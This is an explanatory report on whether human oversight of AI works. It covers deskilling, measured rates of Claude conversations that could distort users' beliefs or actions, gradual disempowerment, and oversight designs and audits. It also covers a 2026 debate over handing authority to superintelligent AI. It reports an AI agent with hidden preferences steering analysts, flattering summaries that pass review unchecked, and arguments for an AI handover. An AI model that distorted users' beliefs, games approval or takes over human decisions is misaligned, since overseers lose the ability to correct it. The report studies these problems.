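*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that this gap is common because data on AI use mostly record people applying skills they already have. Controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI can improve people's performance on a task but leave them no better, or worse, at working without it afterwards. The results depend heavily on how people use the tool, and the paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale.

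Losing a skill does not always reduce a person's control. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sailor with satellite navigation, who can manage without knowing how to steer by the stars. The paper argues that deskilling disempowers people only if they need the skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values. A doctor who must sometimes work without AI, or an engineer responsible for checking AI-written code, still needs the skill.

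### Handing over beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues looked for more personal losses of control in conversations with Claude. They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince him that the forest is only scrubland. It might press him into putting jobs before wildlife when that is not his real view, or draft a public comment that misstates his view, which he sends because he is short of time.

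Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for conversations with AI to distort people's beliefs, values or actions, rather than actual distortion, because a conversation rarely shows what a person truly values. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076 per cent, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

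About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5 per cent on health and under 1 per cent on software development. In one pattern, users asked what to write to a romantic partner, sent the AI's words almost unchanged and came back for the next message.

Signs that beliefs had actually been distorted appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. The researchers found no signs of distorted values. Some users regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret following advice never return to the conversation to say so.

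The rates also depend on the classifier's accuracy, and small errors matter when cases are this rare. More than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. But if it wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 ordinary conversations as showing severe potential distortion of belief, 1.5 million conversations would produce about 750 false cases, and the measured rate implies about 1,140 cases in total. The AI did not introduce most of the potential distortions of belief, and more often agreed with something the user already believed.

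Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favourably than average. Since companies train models partly on people's ratings, training could reward the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that many people may simply want to defer to the assistant. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not say why.

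The low rate for software development does not contradict the farming trial, because Sharma and colleagues screened out purely technical conversations and did not design their classifier to detect an agent favouring one defensible method over another. The studies also concern different kinds of deference. The chatbot users usually asked what to think or do, while the analysts often received the agent's opinion before forming their own.

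### From small delegations to whole institutions

Two of Sharma's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that many small delegations could weaken human influence over society as a whole. Institutions serve people partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers.

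As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at this work, every organisation has a reason to delegate more of it, and one that holds back may lose to its rivals. This doesn't require an AI to seize power, and each step can look sensible to whoever takes it. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens, much like a government that lives on oil. Losses in one area can lead to losses in another. People with less economic power, for instance, may find it harder to win laws that would protect what remains. Kulveit and colleagues think these losses could be permanent.

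Sharma and colleagues add an intermediate stage. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete directly with AI agents. If those teams win through greater efficiency but their work reflects people's values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even while they still have their jobs. The farming trial shows how this could begin. The analysts who used the agent worked faster and made fewer serious errors, but a coin toss decided most of their judgement calls.

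The main reply is that people could use AI to protect their own interests. If an AI reliably does what its user wants, delegating to it can extend that person's influence, as hiring a good lawyer does. AI advisers could warn voters that they were losing power and help them organise. People could also keep a share of the economy by owning AI companies or taxing them.

Even with loyal advisers, companies would face pressure to compete. A company whose AI warned it about the long-term effects of replacing its staff could still go bankrupt if it alone stopped replacing them. Governments have restrained harmful competition before, for example by limiting working hours for every employer at once, so the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear is not inevitable. But citizens would have to recognise the problem while governments still depended on them, and they would need advisers whose own leanings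 did not decide the question for them. The analysts failed to notice the agent's assigned preferences, which is a reason to doubt that this would happen automatically, although an hour of data analysis is very weak evidence about the future of governments.

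## Ways to make oversight effective and to test it, 2022 to 2026

There are several proposals for cases where a person's approval makes little difference to what a system does. Governments could forbid agencies to use a system until the agencies have shown that people can oversee it. Designers and employers could change the tools and the working day so that overseers stay alert and skilled. Software could check routine actions while people set the limits and approve irreversible steps. Supporters of these proposals largely agree that oversight often fails, but disagree about how much human review can improve.

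### Proof before use

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021; published in a law journal in 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by computer, 14 relied on officials to use their discretion, and seven called for meaningful human input without defining it.

Green found that these policies rarely cited evidence that people could provide the oversight required, and that most research suggested they could not. Officials can make decisions worse when they override an algorithm. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Judges also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green acknowledged counterevidence from Allegheny County, where the screeners caught many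 of their program's mistakes.

Green also thinks that a promise of human oversight makes a bad system easier to adopt. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a crime. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, which meant detectives would have to reject 24 of every 25 matches. He argues that the chief and the system's vendors were more responsible than the detectives, because they chose to use it.

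Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing before adopting it. The proposal would rule out some uses, however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would have to show that the algorithm was reliable and that the decision did not depend too heavily on individual discretion. If the agency planned to have people oversee the algorithm, it would have to show through experiments that they could do so, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already had a similar rule requiring city departments to get the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

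The benefits office in the discussion of definitions would have had to test its clerk before buying the scoring model. If the test files had included people with irregular pay, the clerk would probably have signed some wrongful refusals, and the office would have found the flaw before the cleaner lost his money.

The evidence for Green's diagnosis is stronger than the evidence for his remedy. None of the policies he surveyed required agencies to test people and algorithm together before use, so there was no record of how well such a rule works. The main objection to the rule is that it requires evidence for the new system but not for the old one. Suppose clerks working alone wrongly refuse eight eligible people in every 100, and clerks with the model wrongly refuse five. During each year spent on approval, three more people in every 100 would then be wrongly refused benefits. Green replies,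 correctly, that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still pursue other reforms, but those also take time.

Testing beforehand also works better for a scoring model, which does one thing, than for an AI agent, which can combine its tools in more ways than anyone could list in advance.

### Protecting attention and skill

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) start from the problem that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more than its user can read, so the user approves out of habit. Because the user has done less of the work, they understand it less well and become a worse judge of the next action. If the developer then trains the agent on those approvals as a sign of success, it may learn to write confident summaries that people approve without looking further. Mitchell and colleagues infer this last possibility from research on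 flattery by chatbots and do not show it happening.

They want developers and employers to give the overseer's needs the same priority as the agent's abilities. They list more than 20 measures, several of which would change how the benefits clerk works.

*Judging before seeing the advice* means the screen hides the model's score until the clerk has looked at the payslips and recorded her own view, to keep her from anchoring on the score. If she enters "eligible" and the model recommends refusal, she knows to reopen the file. The method has some experimental support, and even Green, who doubts that design can fully repair oversight, calls it promising. But the clerk has to do much of the work the model was meant to save, so an office might use the method only for serious cases and a random sample of the others.

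*Reviewing plans* gives a person fewer and larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than permission prompts. Mitchell and colleagues also propose letting an agent finish a unit of work and then show all its changes together. But users may treat the plan as a reliable account of what the agent will do. A plan to repair an online shop might mention two lines of payment code, while the agent also edits the customer records. A person or a separate program therefore has to compare the plan with the log of the agent's actions.

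*Rotation* moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and doing it without. Employers can also enforce breaks and divide long periods of supervision into shifts. These measures work even if overseers haven't noticed that they are tired.

*Practice without the tool* is meant to preserve the knowledge a reviewer needs. Bainbridge recommended running a plant by hand for part of each shift for the same reason. Suppose the clerk spends half a day a week (three hours and 45 minutes) deciding claims without a score. At 12 minutes each, she would complete about 19. This takes a tenth of her week, but the model has not influenced these decisions, so the office can compare them with what the model would have recommended.

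Mitchell and colleagues also propose that overseers have no stake in the result. A manager whose bonus depends on finishing a project should not approve the agent's work on it, and an employer who wants careful checking should not reward reviewers for volume.

The evidence for these measures is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues combined earlier studies in a position paper but didn't test the measures together. Much of the support for rotation and unaided practice comes from research on older forms of automation.

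The most practical objection is that people may refuse to use tools that slow them down. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. A developer who adds delays could lose customers to one who doesn't, and a programmer in a hurry can switch the delays off. An employer can insist on breaks and unaided practice, but someone using an agent at home has no employer to do so.

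Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines does not show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine only returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that an explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. Green's more fundamental objection is that improving oversight of an unjust system makes it harder to argue that nobody should be using it.

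### Leaving routine checks to software

The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer and security leader at Amazon, thinks companies are wrong to treat human approval of an agent's actions as the gold standard. He compares the reviewer to a new hospital worker who at first runs to every alarm. After enough false alarms, the worker stops responding, and eventually a patient is harmed.

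*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) describes Brandwine's alternative, "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity and narrow permissions, automated guardrails limit what it does, and the logs record whom it was acting for. If Brandwine's agent writes a script that causes an outage, he is responsible even though he didn't approve the script.

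Many versions of this approach keep a person involved in the most dangerous steps. Security leaders at a conference in August 2026 wanted human oversight of high-risk actions, according to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026). ISACA's *RSA 2026 the agent revolution is already here* describes agents that must stop and get a person's digital signature before they transfer money, release code or open sensitive data.

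Sorting actions this way requires an estimate of when a human check is worth its cost. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a simple case, in which a reviewer checks a draft of company accounts. Checking every line takes 27 minutes, and an error that escapes costs ten hours, or 600 minutes. If the check finds every error, it pays when the chance of an error exceeds 27/600, or 4.5 per cent. Real reviewers miss some errors, so a more general rule is to check when

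chance of an error × catch rate × cost of an escaped error > cost of the check

With a catch rate of 70 per cent, the threshold rises to 27/(0.7 × 600), or about 6.4 per cent. If an error is easy to undo and wastes only one hour, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 64 per cent. If it wastes 100 hours, the threshold is 0.64 per cent. Reversibility therefore matters as much as how often the machine is wrong. But some harms, such as a death or an eviction, are hard to express in hours, and the rule's reliability depends on the estimates used. *Counting the Bandages* tested an AI reviewer on this task and found that the reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose, but not in the way the theory predicted.

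Even an action that is reversible in principle may do lasting harm if nobody can stop the system in time. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, 56 per cent of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32 per cent thought they could do it within an hour.

The best evidence for automated checks is Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, in which software blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Waiting for human approval slows agents down, so companies that sell them have a commercial reason to welcome that result, as Hembree points out about Amazon. But decades of research support what Brandwine says about attention.

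A more serious objection is that someone still has to establish that the automated check is right. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that having several models check one another reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. Amazon itself has sometimes returned to human review. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, it added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI after it lost orders in an incident involving advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Narrow permissions might not have prevented the incident, because an agent can give bad advice without exceeding them.

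### A worked audit

Whichever approach an office chooses, it needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch. An auditor at the benefits office could start with the clerk's timetable. If the clerk works 7.5 hours a day, excluding breaks, and handles 400 claims, she has 67.5 seconds for each. If checking the main documents takes five minutes, she can check only 90 claims a day. The auditor can therefore establish, without testing her, that the other 310 get no real check.

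The office could hire four more clerks, since five people could check 450 claims a day, enough to cover all 400 drafts. It could instead sort the claims by how much harm a mistake would do. If 60 of the 400 drafts are refusals, the clerk can check all of those and 30 approvals picked at random. Without the random checks, nobody would notice if the model began approving claims from people who did not qualify.

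The auditor plants errors to find out how well the clerk catches them in five minutes. Specialists take 50 closed claims, agree on the right decision for each and attach a draft with the wrong one. The auditor disguises these claims as new and mixes them into the clerk's work. The clerk knows that the office plants errors, but not which drafts contain them. The software keeps decisions on the planted claims from reaching anyone. Because the claims are closed, the test doesn't mislead the clerk about anyone who is waiting for money.

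The clerk corrects 35 of the 50 drafts, so her catch rate is 35/50, or 70 per cent. Another 50 errors might have given a somewhat different figure by chance. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.7), n is the number of planted errors (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval runs from roughly 56 to 81 per cent. If the office repeated the audit many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. An office that had promised to catch 80 per cent of errors could not conclude from this audit that it had failed. With 140 catches out of 200, the interval would narrow to about 63 to 76 per cent, and the office could conclude that it had missed its target.

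If one draft in 100 contains a planted error, the clerk must check 5,000 claims to see all 50 errors, which takes about 56 working days. The auditor could finish sooner by planting errors in one draft in ten, but people find more errors when errors are common, so the clerk's catch rate would be higher than in normal work. At one in 100, five clerks could see the 50 errors between them in about 11 days. The auditor would then learn the office's catch rate, but little about any one clerk's.

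The result also depends on which errors the auditor plants. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes tests of AI systems that review scientific papers, using 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine learning papers. Most systems found more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. An auditor who plants only blatant errors, such as misspelt names and impossible dates, will therefore overestimate how well the reviewer catches errors in general.

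Missing information is especially hard to spot. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. Omissions were also more common than invented material in a study of AI-written clinical summaries cited in *Flow-by-Flow*, appearing in 3.45 per cent of cases compared with 1.47 per cent. The auditor should therefore remove a payslip from some files and alter figures in others.

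A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so the audit also has to count false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measures both catches and false alarms for an AI program that looks for mistakes in research papers. The researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers and counted how many the program caught. They also examined 316 problems it had reported in 60 published papers and judged which were real. The benefits office could likewise count its clerk's false alarms by asking specialists to re-examine a sample of the drafts the clerk had changed.

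Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people who miss errors should get a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to punish people, and that staff may focus on scoring well. A clerk who learns to recognise planted drafts could score 100 per cent and still miss real mistakes. The office is more likely to get accurate results if it uses them to set workloads as well as to judge the clerk.

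### Why overrides are not catches

An office that never plants errors will probably still know its override rate, because the software records every change. That figure cannot replace the catch rate. Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, c the share of wrong drafts the reviewer changes, and s the share of right drafts the reviewer changes. Then:

override rate = e · c + (1 − e) · s

The office knows only the left side. Even if it also learns how often the model is wrong, many combinations of c and s produce the same total. Suppose two clerks each review 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are wrong:

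| | Careful clerk | Careless clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts changed | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Right drafts changed | 0 of 950 | 30 of 950 |
| Override rate | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Catch rate | 70% | 10% |

Changes in the override rate over time are just as hard to interpret. If a better model gets only ten of 1,000 drafts wrong and the careful clerk still catches 70 per cent of the errors, she changes seven drafts, and her override rate falls from 3.5 to 0.7 per cent. A manager could mistake this for fatigue, because the rate would also be 0.7 per cent if the model had not improved and she was catching only seven of the 50 wrong drafts.

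Some regulators treat frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the human has only a nominal role. Green objects that overrides often do more harm than good, and that an algorithm needing many of them should be improved or withdrawn. Reviewers could also easily meet a target for overrides without reading anything. A clerk who changed 35 drafts at random would have the same 3.5 per cent override rate, but would on average correct about two of the 50 mistakes and spoil 33 correct decisions.

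### Adding another checker

Suppose the office adds a program that checks the drafts and misses 11 per cent of errors, like the automated check in Anthropic's experiment. The clerk misses 30 per cent. If the program is no more likely to miss an error when the clerk has missed it, the share that gets past both is

0.30 × 0.11 = 0.033

or 3.3 per cent. Of 1,000 wrong drafts, 33 would get through. But if the clerk also misses every error that the program misses, 110 would get through, or 11 per cent. The clerk then adds nothing to the program's catch rate, and anyone who assumed independence would expect less than a third of the real number of errors.

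Checkers often miss the same things because they look at the same evidence or trust the same source. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a lawsuit in which a lawyer cited court cases that did not exist. The trial court then relied on them in its order, and the mistake was discovered only on appeal. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved nearly all the dangerous commands that the automated check allowed. Litvak's systems overlapped only partly, so pooling them raised the total from 71 to 93. Adding more systems of the same kind would not necessarily have found the seven deletions.

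The office can reduce the overlap in what the clerk and the program miss by giving them different evidence. The program could compare each claim with tax records while the clerk reads the payslips, and both checks should be finished before either result is shared. To measure the overlap, the auditor has to give both the same planted errors and count those that both miss. With 50 planted errors, the auditor would expect about two joint misses if the checkers miss errors independently and five or six if their misses overlap completely, so telling the two cases apart reliably would take a much larger audit.

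### Whether to hand over decisions at all

Audits and better tools are worthwhile only if people should keep some decisions. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies publicly debated whether people should still do so when AI is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person.

In an Axios report of 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Madison Mills (2026) cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic who said that some employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to AI systems. The argument, similar to the one for self-driving cars, is that once an AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, insisting on human control would cause avoidable deaths and so be irrational or even unethical.

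Mills reported that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Amodei also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Leaders at rival companies rejected the idea of a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people "should not be okay" with handing society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek. They hold that people are entitled to decide their own future, and showing that a machine makes better decisions would not refute that claim.

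Some people who expect machines to take over from humans do not want it to happen. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force in society. He said people held this view because they thought the change was inevitable, not because they thought it was good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone building AI at a large company who called rule by a benevolent AI "not my preferred outcome" but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed.

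Amodei replied within hours that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that he said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that a more efficient government would not justify giving up self-determination. He opposed letting AI govern society, but said letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug could save lives. He accepted limits on these tasks too, such as slowing deployment when job losses come too fast or when AI is building its own successors without enough human supervision. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its report.

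Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans.

The reply did not persuade everyone. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's own writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that any of the companies has a workable alternative to a handover. The only other plan he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI.

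Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is clearest when everyone agrees on what counts as success, such as fewer road deaths, and less clear when the task includes choosing the goal. The agent in the farming trial was only helping with an analysis, but by steering people towards one measure of productivity, it could influence whether thousands of farms received a service.

People also need to be able to take a task back. A city that lets AI drive its buses can return to human drivers if crashes increase, as long as it still has people who can drive them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People might then still have the legal right to overrule the machines, but they would have little basis for deciding when to do so.
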